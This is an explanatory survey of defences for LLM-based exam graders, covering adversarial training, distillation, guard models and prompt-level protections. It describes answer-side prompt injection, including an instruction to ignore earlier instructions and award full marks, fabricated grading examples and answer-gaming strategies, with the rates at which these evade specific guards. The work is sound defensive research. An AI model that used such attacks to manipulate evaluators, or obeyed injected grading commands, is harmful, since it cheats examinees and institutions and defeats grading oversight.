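# Adversarial Training and Knowledge Distillation as Defences for LLM-Based Grading Systems

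## How an LLM grades answers, and how adversarial training and distillation are meant to protect it

In automatic grading, software marks written answers. Earlier systems typically had to learn from large sets of answers that people had already scored. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can grade from a written description of what earns marks, which makes it much easier to set up for a new question. But because an LLM can follow instructions in ordinary language, it may also follow instructions that an examinee writes into an answer.

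One proposed defence combines two training methods. Adversarial training trains a model on manipulated inputs, each paired with the correct output. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The combination is meant to produce a grader that resists manipulation and costs little to run.

### What the grader receives and returns

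A grader takes a question, a rubric (the written criteria for awarding marks) and an answer, and returns a score or a label of correct or incorrect. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, write it as a function $f_\theta(q, a, r)$ of the question, the answer and the rubric, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The model receives one long prompt with the answer somewhere in the middle, and the examinee usually learns only the final score. A common measure of grading quality on honest work is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the grader's score and the human score. On such work, LLM graders can perform comparably to human teaching assistants, as they did in a real bioinformatics course described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), with the help of careful rubrics and examples that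 the assistants had graded.

An LLM grader is vulnerable because it processes the rubric and the examinee's answer in the same way. It splits the whole prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each token to a vector, and works on the full sequence at once. Nothing in this process forces the model to follow the rubric and treat the answer only as text to be graded. A grading prompt can put markers around the answer and warn the model to ignore any commands between them. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such markers and warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

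*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, offering a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation. The result leaves open how rare successful attacks can become, and training aims to make them rare. Using a single stream is also a design choice. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), models that received the system prompt, the user's input and the response in separate streams had lower attack success on nearly every benchmark, without any adversarial training. But this requires a different kind of model, and a school that uses an ordinary LLM has only one stream.

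*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a line to each essay telling the grader to ignore its earlier instructions and assign the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points. The prompt had no protection of any kind, so these figures describe an undefended grader.

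### Injection and gaming

Instructions to the grader inside an examinee's answer are an *answer-side prompt injection*. Li and colleagues describe the examinee's problem as an optimisation. The examinee keeps the clean answer $a$, adds a string $x$ to produce the attacked answer $a'$, and wants the string with the largest total gain:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} \big[ s(a'_{ij}) - s(a_{ij}) \big]$$

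Here $s$ is the score that the grader gives an answer under its own question and rubric, $i$ indexes questions and $j$ indexes answers. The difference in brackets is the *score shift*. The same string must work for every question because examinees rarely know the questions or rubrics beforehand. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal. Li and colleagues count any rise in the score as a success, so a gain of one mark counts as much as a gain of nine, and the rate means little unless the score shift is reported with it.

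A *gaming strategy* is a way of writing an answer to earn credit without the required knowledge, and it needs no instructions to the grader. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated three such strategies for exam questions about medical cases: copying words from the case description, submitting a summary of the case, and listing a correct diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones. The grader under attack, ACTA, has no instructions to override, because it finds the most similar answer in a store of human-scored answers and copies its label if the similarity is high enough. Gaming exploits whatever features a grader has come to associate with good answers, so immunity to injected commands does not protect against it. The usual measure of gaming is the *false positive rate*, the share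 of answers deserving no credit that the grader marks correct.

The distinction matters for training because it affects how the correct score is determined. An injected command earns no marks, so an answer containing one should get the same score as it would without the command. Developers can therefore produce thousands of training pairs by pasting commands into answers with known scores. A string of words copied from the question has no clean version, so somebody has to decide what score it deserves. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues labelled all their simulated answers incorrect, accepting that three of them exactly matched real correct answers.

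### Adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes that the attacker may make, and train against the worst of them. For a grader, with $\mathcal{S}(a)$ as the set of permitted attacked versions of an answer and $y$ as the mark the answer deserves, their objective becomes

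$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,r,a,y)} \left[ \max_{a' \in \mathcal{S}(a)} L\big(f_\theta(q, a', r),\, y\big) \right]$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from $y$. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of answers, a search finds the attacked versions that do the most damage to the grader as it currently stands. An update to the weights then moves the scores of those versions towards the right marks, and the next search faces a slightly different grader.

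If training makes the loss small even for the worst permitted change, no permitted change can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues regard this guarantee as the method's main attraction. It covers only changes in the set $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the search finds the worst change in that set.

Text makes both conditions harder to meet. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ can be "change every pixel by at most a tiny amount", which doesn't change what the image shows. For answers, the set has to include additions like "ignore the rubric" but exclude edits that deserve marks. Otherwise the training teaches the grader to withhold credit from better answers. Simply counting changed words can't separate the two kinds of edit, because inserting "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The search is also harder because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel.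 Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), lists the usual substitutes: following gradients among the token vectors, trying out insertions, deletions and swaps of tokens, and training a second model to write the attacks. Running any of these at every training step multiplies the computation required.

A cheaper version replaces the search with $K$ attacks that the developer picks in advance. Write $A_k(a)$ for the answer after attack $k$:

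$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,r,a,y)} \left[ L\big(f_\theta(q, a, r),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_\theta(q, A_k(a), r),\, y\big) \right]$$

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues took a similar approach. They produced a fixed pool of about 15,800 simulated gaming answers and, in their first experiment, added 70% of it to the real answers in the training set. Mądry and colleagues treat such augmentation as a rough solution to the inner problem that improves as the developer adds more kinds of attack. But as the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes, adding attacked examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack, and an examinee needs only one wording that the pool lacks.

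### Distillation

Distillation in its modern form goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a raw number $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible output and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose a grader can give a 4, a 5 or a 9, with logits of 6, 3 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At temperature 3 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softer version makes visible that the teacher ranks 5 well above 9 as an alternative, and the student model trains on that ranking as well as on the winning score. The full loss mixes two terms:

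$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \alpha\,\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradients of the first term shrinking as $1/\tau^2$. After training, the student model runs at temperature 1.

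Many commercial models return only text, with no probabilities. *Response-based distillation* makes do with that. The teacher answers a pool of prompts, and the student model learns to assign high probability to each written reply $y$, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

A written "4/10" carries less information than a distribution over scores, because the text is the same whether or not the teacher came close to giving a 5. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives one general formula for a range of techniques, the expected mismatch between the teacher and student models over a distillation dataset. The developer chooses the measure of mismatch and the dataset, and the choice of dataset is critical for robustness.

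Both methods involve fine-tuning, which takes fewer resources with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only two thin matrices whose product is added to it, $W = W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the added weights (a LoRA adapter) took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full fine-tuned copy.

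### The two-step recipe

The combined defence adversarially trains a large grader, then distils it into a small one. There are two reasons for this order. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs, which favours starting with a large model. Adversarial training is also slow, because it needs fresh attacks for every batch. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, suggest doing it once, on a single teacher, and then distilling as many small models from that teacher as needed.

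Distillation is also expected to reduce costs and protect privacy. A small model costs less per answer, which is why *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) used GPT-4o's judgements to train an evaluator with 8 billion weights. A small model can also run on an institution's own computers, so that examinees' answers stay there. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) lists privacy as one advantage of response-based distillation, along with its ability to use hosted teachers whose internals are closed. The privacy gain has limits, though. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, cites studies in which student models inherited memorised training examples from their teachers.

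Cheap local grading may not need distillation. In *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), small open models graded as well as a large one, or better, without fine-tuning. If that result holds elsewhere, the main reason to distil a grader would be to pass the larger model's robustness on to the smaller one.

Maloyan expects the student model to inherit the teacher's robustness along with its accuracy if the procedure "is configured appropriately", but a few lines later says only that distillation from a robust teacher "can transfer part of this robustness". Goldblum and colleagues measured this transfer in image classifiers. Their adversarially trained teacher classified 44.46% of images correctly under attack, and a smaller network distilled from it on unmodified images alone still managed 38.21%. However, the same small network reached only 5.46%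 when distilled from a larger teacher of about the same robustness (45.75%), and on a harder dataset a teacher at 28.36% produced a student at 1.30%.

The expectation that adversarial training and distillation will protect graders is almost untested. Li and colleagues tried only defences that need no training and left fine-tuning for later work. Nobody appears to have adversarially trained a grader, distilled it and then attacked both models, so the evidence has to come from experiments that use only one of the two methods or that test other kinds of model.

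### A grader that scores 4 and 9

If a robust teacher gives an answer 4 out of 10, and still gives it 4 after the examinee adds a command to award full marks, the teacher's score shift is zero, as it should be.

Suppose a developer distils this teacher on clean answers only. The training loss compares the two models' scores on the clean answer and on thousands of other clean answers. The student also gives the clean answer a 4, and suppose it matches the teacher perfectly on the rest, so the loss is zero. The student gives the attacked answer a 9, but this doesn't increase the loss because the attacked answer wasn't in the training data. Testing on fresh clean answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, as both models could have the same MAE against human scores.

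Wang states formally that a distillation objective constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs it samples. A student model that matches its teacher there may not match it elsewhere, and Wang calls assuming that it will the "retention assumption". The paper lists adversarial robustness among the properties that can be lost while the headline score stays the same.

The example shows that 4 and 9 are both possible. How likely each is depends on how the student model generalises from clean answers to attacked ones, and some evidence is encouraging. Hinton and colleagues distilled a handwritten-digit recogniser using data with every 3 removed. After they corrected the output bias for 3, a single number, the student model recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits had evidently carried much information about 3s. But nobody had designed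 those 3s to cause errors. A student model that starts as a general-purpose LLM has also already been trained to follow instructions, which makes the 9 more likely, and training it on scores for honest answers does little to remove that tendency.

### What to put in the distillation data

The obvious remedy is to include attacked answers. There are two ways to do this, and they differ in much the same way as the two forms of adversarial training. Below, $T$ is the teacher model, $S$ is the student model, and $D$ measures how far apart their outputs are.

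| Distillation data | Loss | What a zero loss establishes | The student model in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | $D(T(a), S(a))$ | Agreement on clean answers | Can give 4 and 9 |
| Clean answers and a fixed set of attacks | $D(T(a), S(a)) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D(T(a), S(A_k(a)))$ | Agreement on clean answers and on the listed attacks | Gives 4 under listed wordings, possibly 9 under others |
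| Attacks searched for against the student model | $\max_{a' \in \mathcal{S}(a)} D(T(a), S(a'))$ | Agreement over the whole permitted set, if the search is good enough | Gives 4 under every permitted wording |

*Adversarial distillation* trains a student model to match a robust teacher on attacked inputs. The method of Goldblum and colleagues belongs in the last row. At each step, it searches for the image change that most damages the current student's performance, then trains the student to give the changed image the same output that the teacher gives the original. With the same teacher, the student scored 38.21% when distilled on clean images and 50.22% with this method, higher than the teacher's own 44.46%. The search is much harder for text, for the same reasons as in adversarial training. If it misses the wording that gives a 9, the loss is low, just as it would be if the student were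 robust.

Two recent defences for general-purpose LLMs use the middle row. Both are forms of *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. In *SecOPD* (2026), the student model replies to an attacked input, and the frozen copy scores the words of that reply given the clean input. *RAISED* (2026) uses the probabilities recorded from the frozen model as the target whether or not an injection is present.

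All these losses take their target from the teacher's output on the *clean* input, so hardening the teacher first, as the two-step recipe does, adds little. An unhardened teacher that would give the attacked answer a 9 still gives the clean answer a 4, which is the same target a hardened teacher would supply. Hardening matters more in Maloyan's version of adversarial distillation, which compares the two models on the same attacked input, $D(S(a'), T(a'))$, because a teacher fooled by the attack would train the student model to be fooled too. A hardened teacher is also useful when no clean version exists, as with gaming answers or a pile of real submissions in which nobody knows who has tried to manipulate the grader.

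### Where robustness can be lost

Adversarial training and distillation can fail to protect the grader in four ways. The distillation data may lack adversarial answers, the student model may be too small, the teacher may pass on its own flaws, and real attacks may differ from those used in training.

The failure in the 4-and-9 example comes from missing data. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) likewise reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes matching the two models' input gradients as well as their outputs. But adding attacked data doesn't always help. In *RoSearch* (2021), the teacher was an adversarially fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. Little of its robustness transferred to the small student models, even when the distillation data included the attacked examples from its fine-tuning. This may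 be because those examples targeted the teacher's weaknesses, while the students had different ones that only a search against the students would find.

The student network's size can't be the whole explanation, although robust networks seem to need a lot of capacity. Goldblum and colleagues' small network did well with one teacher and badly with another. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also reports that some of the most robust teachers produced students with poor robustness, with no consistent trend across teacher architectures.

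Even when distillation works as intended, it copies the teacher's flaws. If the hardened teacher still gives a 9 to one particular wording, or overrates long answers, the student model minimises its loss by reproducing those scores. Distillation can also make a flaw worse. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a bias planted in a teacher appeared in a larger share of the student model's responses than of the teacher's.

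Unfamiliar attacks threaten the teacher as much as the student model. Maloyan notes that a model robust to word substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrases or single-character changes, and that defending against one class of attack sometimes increases vulnerability to another. Attacking both models with the same new wordings would show whether the teacher lacked robustness to them or the student model lost it during distillation. If the teacher still gives a 4 while the student model gives a 9, the robustness was lost during distillation, whereas a 9 from both means the teacher also lacked it.

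## How easily graders are manipulated, and what defences without training achieve

Training a grader to resist manipulation is worthwhile only if it then does better than an ordinary grader with simple defences that need no training. It is hard to say how much protection an ordinary grader needs, because tests of current models have given conflicting results.

### Two studies that disagree

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, an injected instruction raised the score of every essay, by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. The researchers call the test "not a systematic analysis". It used 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays, one injected sentence and one model, GPT-4.1. Without the injection, GPT-4.1 gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, so scores could rise by only about 9 points on average, and the injection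 produced roughly 70% of that possible gain.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, on short science answers from the SciEntsBank dataset. Given five labels to choose from, the model labelled over 90% of the attacked inputs "contradictory", "irrelevant" or "non-domain", none of which is a pass.

The most important difference is probably that the Estonian researchers kept each essay and added to it, while Deng and colleagues replaced the whole answer with a fixed string, leaving no real work that might deserve some credit. The scales also differ. The Estonian prompt graded one rubric category at a time, using nine separate calls per essay, each worth 0 to 3 points. All nine calls contained the injected sentence, so an attack that worked on only two or three of them still raised the total.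 The single label out of five that Deng and colleagues used is much less sensitive to small gains. The models and languages differ as well, and neither team tested the other's attack.

Deng and colleagues credit their prompt, which included the rubric. That explanation looks weak by itself, because Li and colleagues' prompt contained a rubric and a reference answer, and their attacks still raised the score in 56.9% of attempts, averaged over five graders. Unlike Deng and colleagues, Li and colleagues kept the examinee's original answer.

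Of the small changes that Deng and colleagues made to real answers, replacing words with synonyms reduced Qwen's agreement with the human labels the most. This is mainly a risk to honest examinees, who might lose marks for an unusual word. Even that risk is uncertain, because in the failures the researchers examined, the automatic replacement had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so a lower mark may have been correct.

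In Li and colleagues' tests, success also depended heavily on the kind of attack. They tried hand-written commands, commands refined automatically by another model, and long runs of fabricated grading examples in which poor answers receive full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher score in fewer than 10% of attempts with either kind of command, but in 20% to 72% of attempts with the fabricated examples, depending on the dataset. Hand-written commands succeeded every time against Llama-3.1-8B, with average gains of 40% to 83% of the scale. A school might run a model of about that size on its own computers, so a distilled grader could well start from a model this vulnerable.

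### What happened in a real course

*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a generative AI course at National Taiwan University in which GPT-4 graded six assignments for 1,028 people. In an end-of-term survey, 47% of respondents said they had tried to manipulate the grader. The figure for the second homework, an essay, was 44%.

These numbers are high, but the course made manipulation unusually easy. The teachers didn't ban it because they considered the grader's weaknesses part of the subject. Students had the grading prompt and enough free quota to run the grader about 80 times per assignment, and they chose which result to hand in. They had also signed up for a course on AI. The rate was 51% among those from electrical engineering and computer science, compared with 27% among those from liberal arts. Students would presumably make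 fewer attempts in an exam with a single submission, a hidden prompt and a penalty for cheating, but data from one course isn't enough to estimate how many fewer.

The attempts often worked, even though the grading prompt included an instruction to disregard any changes to the criteria. Chiang and colleagues regraded several submissions 20 times each. One contained only a request for full marks and averaged 8.5 out of 10, with scores from 0 to 10. Another, which added an extra task for the grader to mark, got 10 every time. A third got 94 every time, although the maximum was 10.

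The first of these succeeded largely because of how the score was extracted. GPT-4 judged that the submission deserved a low score, but it sometimes repeated the submission's text in its reply, and the program that searched the reply for a final score picked up the one in the repeated text. An attack that replaces the whole answer can therefore succeed if the surrounding software extracts the wrong score, which is another reason not to generalise from Deng and colleagues' result.

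The teachers rewrote their prompts after seeing the attacks on the second homework, but at the last assignment examinees still reported that the grader was very easy to fool.

### Protective instructions and guard models

Li and colleagues tested two defences that do not change the grader's weights. The first adds instructions to the grading prompt that mark the examinee's answer as untrusted, list common kinds of manipulation to disregard, and restate the official rubric after the answer. The second uses a separate guard model to screen each answer for injected text before it reaches the grader. PIGuard, an off-the-shelf prompt-injection detector, did best overall.

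The table shows the attack success rate under each defence, where any rise in the score counts as a success. The average score shift, as a percentage of the scale, is in brackets.

| Grader | Hand-written commands: instructions | Hand-written commands: PIGuard | Fabricated examples: instructions | Fabricated examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% (+11) | 6% (+3) | 73% (+12) | 15% (+4) |
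| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% (+32) | 22% (+5) | 56% (+21) | 23% (+8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% (−3) | 1% (0) | 40% (+12) | 16% (+6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% (+4) | 4% (+1) | 84% (+40) | 17% (+9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% (+55) | 7% (+2) | 73% (+30) | 18% (+5) |

Protective instructions changed scores on honest work by less than 1% on average. Their benefit varied by model and type of attack. On Qwen3-4B they cut the success rate of hand-written commands from about 60% to 23%, but fabricated examples succeeded about 84% of the time with or without the instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B they barely helped against commands. Claude's negative shift means that it scored attacked answers slightly lower than clean ones, which is also an error unless the school has decided to penalise injection.

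PIGuard's columns are the harder ones for a trained grader to beat, but they somewhat overstate its performance because Li and colleagues assumed that whenever the guard caught an attack, the answer would receive its original clean score. In practice, somebody has to remove the injected text or mark the answer by hand.

PIGuard appears to flag few honest answers. Li and colleagues don't state a false alarm rate, but their accuracy, precision and recall for hand-written commands imply that it flagged roughly 0.4% of honest answers. Missed attacks are a bigger problem. PIGuard caught 94% of hand-written commands, but only about three quarters of those in essays, compared with nearly all of those in short answers. It caught 78% of the fabricated examples. This kind of protection can also be narrow. The second-best guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of hand-written commands but only 6.5% of the automatically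 refined ones and 3.3% of the fabricated examples.

A guard that looks for injected text will also miss most answers written to game a grader, because they contain none. For example, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues used copied case descriptions against a medical grader.

### AEGIS: improving the detection prompt automatically

A school can also ask an LLM whether a submission contains an attempt to manipulate its grade. The wording of that question matters a lot, and *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) searches for a good wording automatically. It alternates between attack and defence, as adversarial training does, but each update rewrites a prompt instead of changing the model's weights.

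One round goes as follows:

1. The system holds the detection prompt fixed and looks for attack texts that raise scores while escaping detection.
2. It freezes the best attack and runs the current detection prompts on manipulated and honest articles.
3. An LLM receives a description of the mistakes and writes advice on improving the prompt. Liu and colleagues call this advice a "textual gradient", because it has the same job as the gradient in ordinary training. The system stores earlier advice so that the LLM doesn't keep repeating it.
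4. The LLM rewrites the prompt in line with the advice. Some rewrites aim to catch more attacks and others to clear more honest articles.
5. The system scores the new prompts, keeps the best few, and picks a winner on articles it has held back. The attacker's next turn begins against that winner.

The system ranks attacks partly by how much of the available headroom they capture,

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(a') - s(a)}{s_{\max} - s(a)},$$

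where $s_{\max}$ is the top score. It ranks detection prompts by

$$S_{\text{defence}} = 0.5\,\text{TPR} + 0.5\,\text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of manipulated submissions that the prompt flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest ones that it lets through.

Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds with GPT-4.1-mini, using only 50 GPT-written articles. They then tested the final prompt on 143 manipulated and 100 honest real submissions from the National Taiwan University course that Chiang and colleagues describe. It had a TPR of 0.84 and a TNR of 0.89, compared with 0.64 and 0.91 for a hand-written detection prompt adapted from the one used in the course. The final prompt caught about 29 more manipulated submissions than the hand-written one. It also raised two more false alarms, which is too few to take very seriously.

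Real people wrote the attacks in the test set, which makes it realistic, but it is unusual because Liu and colleagues selected attacks that had earned full marks and escaped detection, and the writers had been able to practise on the grader. This may explain why Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, say that manipulation is easy to detect afterwards. They cite a GPT-4 check that flagged about 44% of submissions to the second homework, the same as the share of people who admitted trying to manipulate the grader. Matching percentages don't show that the check flagged the right people, and a similar prompt missed 36% of the attacks Liu and colleagues selected.

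A TNR of 0.89 would be a serious problem in most exams. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 examinees try to manipulate the grader. At the rates Liu and colleagues report, the prompt would flag about 17 of them, along with about 108 honest examinees. The final prompt instructs the model to report an attack whenever there is any ambiguity, which probably contributes to the false alarms. PIGuard's false alarm rate is far lower, but it was measured on different answers, and detectors don't perform consistently across datasets. For example, versions of Llama Guard, a general safety filter, caught none of the attacks in nearly all of Li and colleagues' test conditions, but caught 61% of the attacks from Taiwan.

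The optimised prompts don't transfer well to small models. The prompt developed on GPT-4.1-mini reached a TPR of 0.98 on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.39 on the smaller Flash-Lite and 0.15 on GPT-4.1-nano. The wording was part of the problem, since four rounds of optimisation on Flash-Lite itself raised its TPR to 0.89, with a TNR of 0.81. But GPT-4.1-nano reached a TPR of only 0.34 even with prompts developed for it. Some models may be too weak to defend through a prompt, and training would help these models most.

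Liu and colleagues found that their detection prompt caught fewer new attacks when they optimised it against a fixed set of attacks than when the attacks kept changing. Adversarial training on a fixed pool of attacks has the same weakness, so the result bears on how to choose the training data, even though they did not change the model's weights.

### Cleaning the input and limiting the output

Some protections don't depend on a model's judgement. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, built several into a grader for Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code, text and figures. Before grading, the software strips invisible characters that can hide instructions and puts markers around the examinee's text. It also replaces any copies of those markers inside the text, so that an examinee can't fake the end of the answer. After grading, it accepts the model's reply only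 in a fixed format and forces the score into the permitted range.

The fixed format would have prevented the accident in the Taiwanese course, when the program read a score out of repeated text. The range limit would have turned the 94 into a 10, which is valid but still full marks. The system relies on instructors to catch such errors when they review every score before release. Their review may not be reliable, as Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) warn in *When AI Is Fooled* that injected instructions can easily get past a teacher's oversight.

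Hajizada and colleagues tested the system on 21 synthetic notebooks, made from a weak answer to each of three questions and six attacked versions of each answer. No attack raised a score from GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1-mini, all six kinds of attack raised the score on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10, but none did on the other two. That gain is uncertain because all six attacked versions were compared with the same clean answer. If the model happened to mark that answer a point too low, every attack would appear to work. Such an error is plausible, since GPT-4.1-mini gave only 47.8% of the examinees in the real course the same total in five repeated gradings.

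GPT-4.1 was also easy to manipulate in the Estonian study, where it had no protection. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the cleaning and the output limits. Grading the same 21 notebooks with the defences switched off would show this, but Hajizada and colleagues report no such run.

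## Adversarial training of a medical short-answer grader

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested adversarial training on a grader for medical exams. Most of them work at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a US organisation that produces exams for medical schools, and they had tens of thousands of real exam answers. Their grader, ACTA, is not a generative LLM, so the results are direct evidence of what training can do against gaming but only indirect evidence about LLM graders.

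### How ACTA grades an answer

ACTA (Analysis of Clinical Text for Assessment) grades an answer by finding the most similar human-scored answer to the same question and copying its label (Suen, Yaneva and colleagues, 2023, *ACTA*). An encoder called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, known as an embedding, and the software compares the new answer's vector with the stored ones. If the closest match isn't similar enough, a person grades the answer. Sentence-BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies LLMs, but ACTA generates no text and doesn't take the question's text as input.

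An ordinary encoder places texts with similar meanings close together. A grader needs something slightly different, because a right and a wrong diagnosis can be closely related. Suen and colleagues therefore adjusted the encoder by contrastive learning, which trains on pairs of answers to the same question. If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the loss for a pair is

$$L = \ell\, d^2 + (1-\ell)\,\max(0,\; m-d)^2$$

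where $\ell$ is 1 if the two answers have the same label and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls answers with the same label together. The second pushes answers with different labels apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$, which was 0.5. Two wrong answers count as having the same label even if they have nothing else in common, so the encoder learns to group answers by score as well as by meaning.

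Suen and colleagues set the similarity threshold at .95. In a test on about 2,500 answers, ACTA left 172 for people to grade, compared with 684 when it used the encoder without contrastive learning. On the answers it graded, its F1 score was .972. F1 combines precision (the share of answers marked correct that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers marked correct), with a maximum of 1. With a threshold of .65, almost no answers went to a person, and F1 was still at least .95.

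The threshold also affects whether gaming works. A strange answer that resembles nothing in the store goes to a person under a strict threshold but may earn marks under a loose one. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't state which threshold they used or how many gaming answers fell below it, so their false positive rates may not apply to ACTA at other thresholds.

### Three simulated gaming strategies

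Attacks on short-answer graders predate LLM grading. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) got a grader to accept up to 60% of answers made by shuffling the words of real ones. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) found short phrases that raised the marks of wrong answers, even on graders other than the one used to find them. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarise later work, including a 2023 method by Filighera and others that added irrelevant but carefully chosen words, and a 2025 study by Baldwin and others of a similarity-based medical grader. In the medical study, giving several answers, only one of them right, succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 6% to 16% for five strategies based on the case description.

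Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues adapted their own strategies from that study. Their dataset contained 36,735 real answers by 24,235 examinees to 71 questions, each describing a patient and asking for something like the most likely diagnosis. In one example, a 26-year-old man has tingling fingers and toes and increasingly weak legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the expected answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. They added 14,657 strings of words copied from the case description (consecutive, scattered or restricted to medical terms), 573 case summaries written by ChatGPT, and 584 "mixed" answers, which list wrong diagnoses alongside a correct one. The exam's scoring guidelines treat mixed answers as incorrect.

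They then ran two adversarial training experiments. In the first, they trained ACTA on all three strategies and tested it on the 30% of gaming answers left out of the training set. In the second, they trained it on two strategies and tested it on the third, repeating this until each strategy had been left out once. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Gaming strategy | No adversarial training | Trained on all three strategies | Trained only on the other two |
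|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mixed answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

ACTA's F1 score on real answers was .9845 before adversarial training and about .98 afterwards. The initial rate of 43.5% for mixed answers is surprising for such an accurate grader. But ACTA grades by similarity, and a mixed answer contains a correct answer, so its vector probably lies close to those of correct answers in the store.

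Training on all three strategies clearly worked against those strategies, although the test was fairly easy. The same 71 questions appeared in training and testing, and the training set averaged about 145 copied-word answers per question, so many of the test answers must have closely resembled answers ACTA was trained on. The figures for the other two strategies also rest on few cases. Thirty per cent of the mixed answers is about 175, so a rate of 4.1% means roughly seven got past ACTA.

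The added answers could have helped in two ways. Training on them changes the encoder's weights, as adversarial training normally does. ACTA also searches its training set for the closest match, so the added answers were probably searched too, and a new gaming answer could match an old one labelled incorrect. An LLM grader that doesn't search stored answers would get only the first benefit. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't separate the two effects, which they could have done by adding the gaming answers to the set ACTA searches while leaving the encoder unchanged.

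### Protection against an unfamiliar strategy

The second experiment is more informative, because a real examinee may use a strategy that the developer didn't think of. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that there is "a transfer of learning between strategies", which might protect against unforeseen ones. Their results support this for two of the three strategies. ACTA's acceptance rate for mixed answers fell from 43.5% to 6.7%, even though its training included none, and it rejected summaries almost as well without training on them as with it.

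Adversarial training on summaries and mixed answers did not transfer to copied words. The rate was 6.1% without adversarial training and 6.7% with it. Repeating the experiment with four other encoders gave rates between 6.0% and 6.4%, so the lack of improvement was not specific to one training run.

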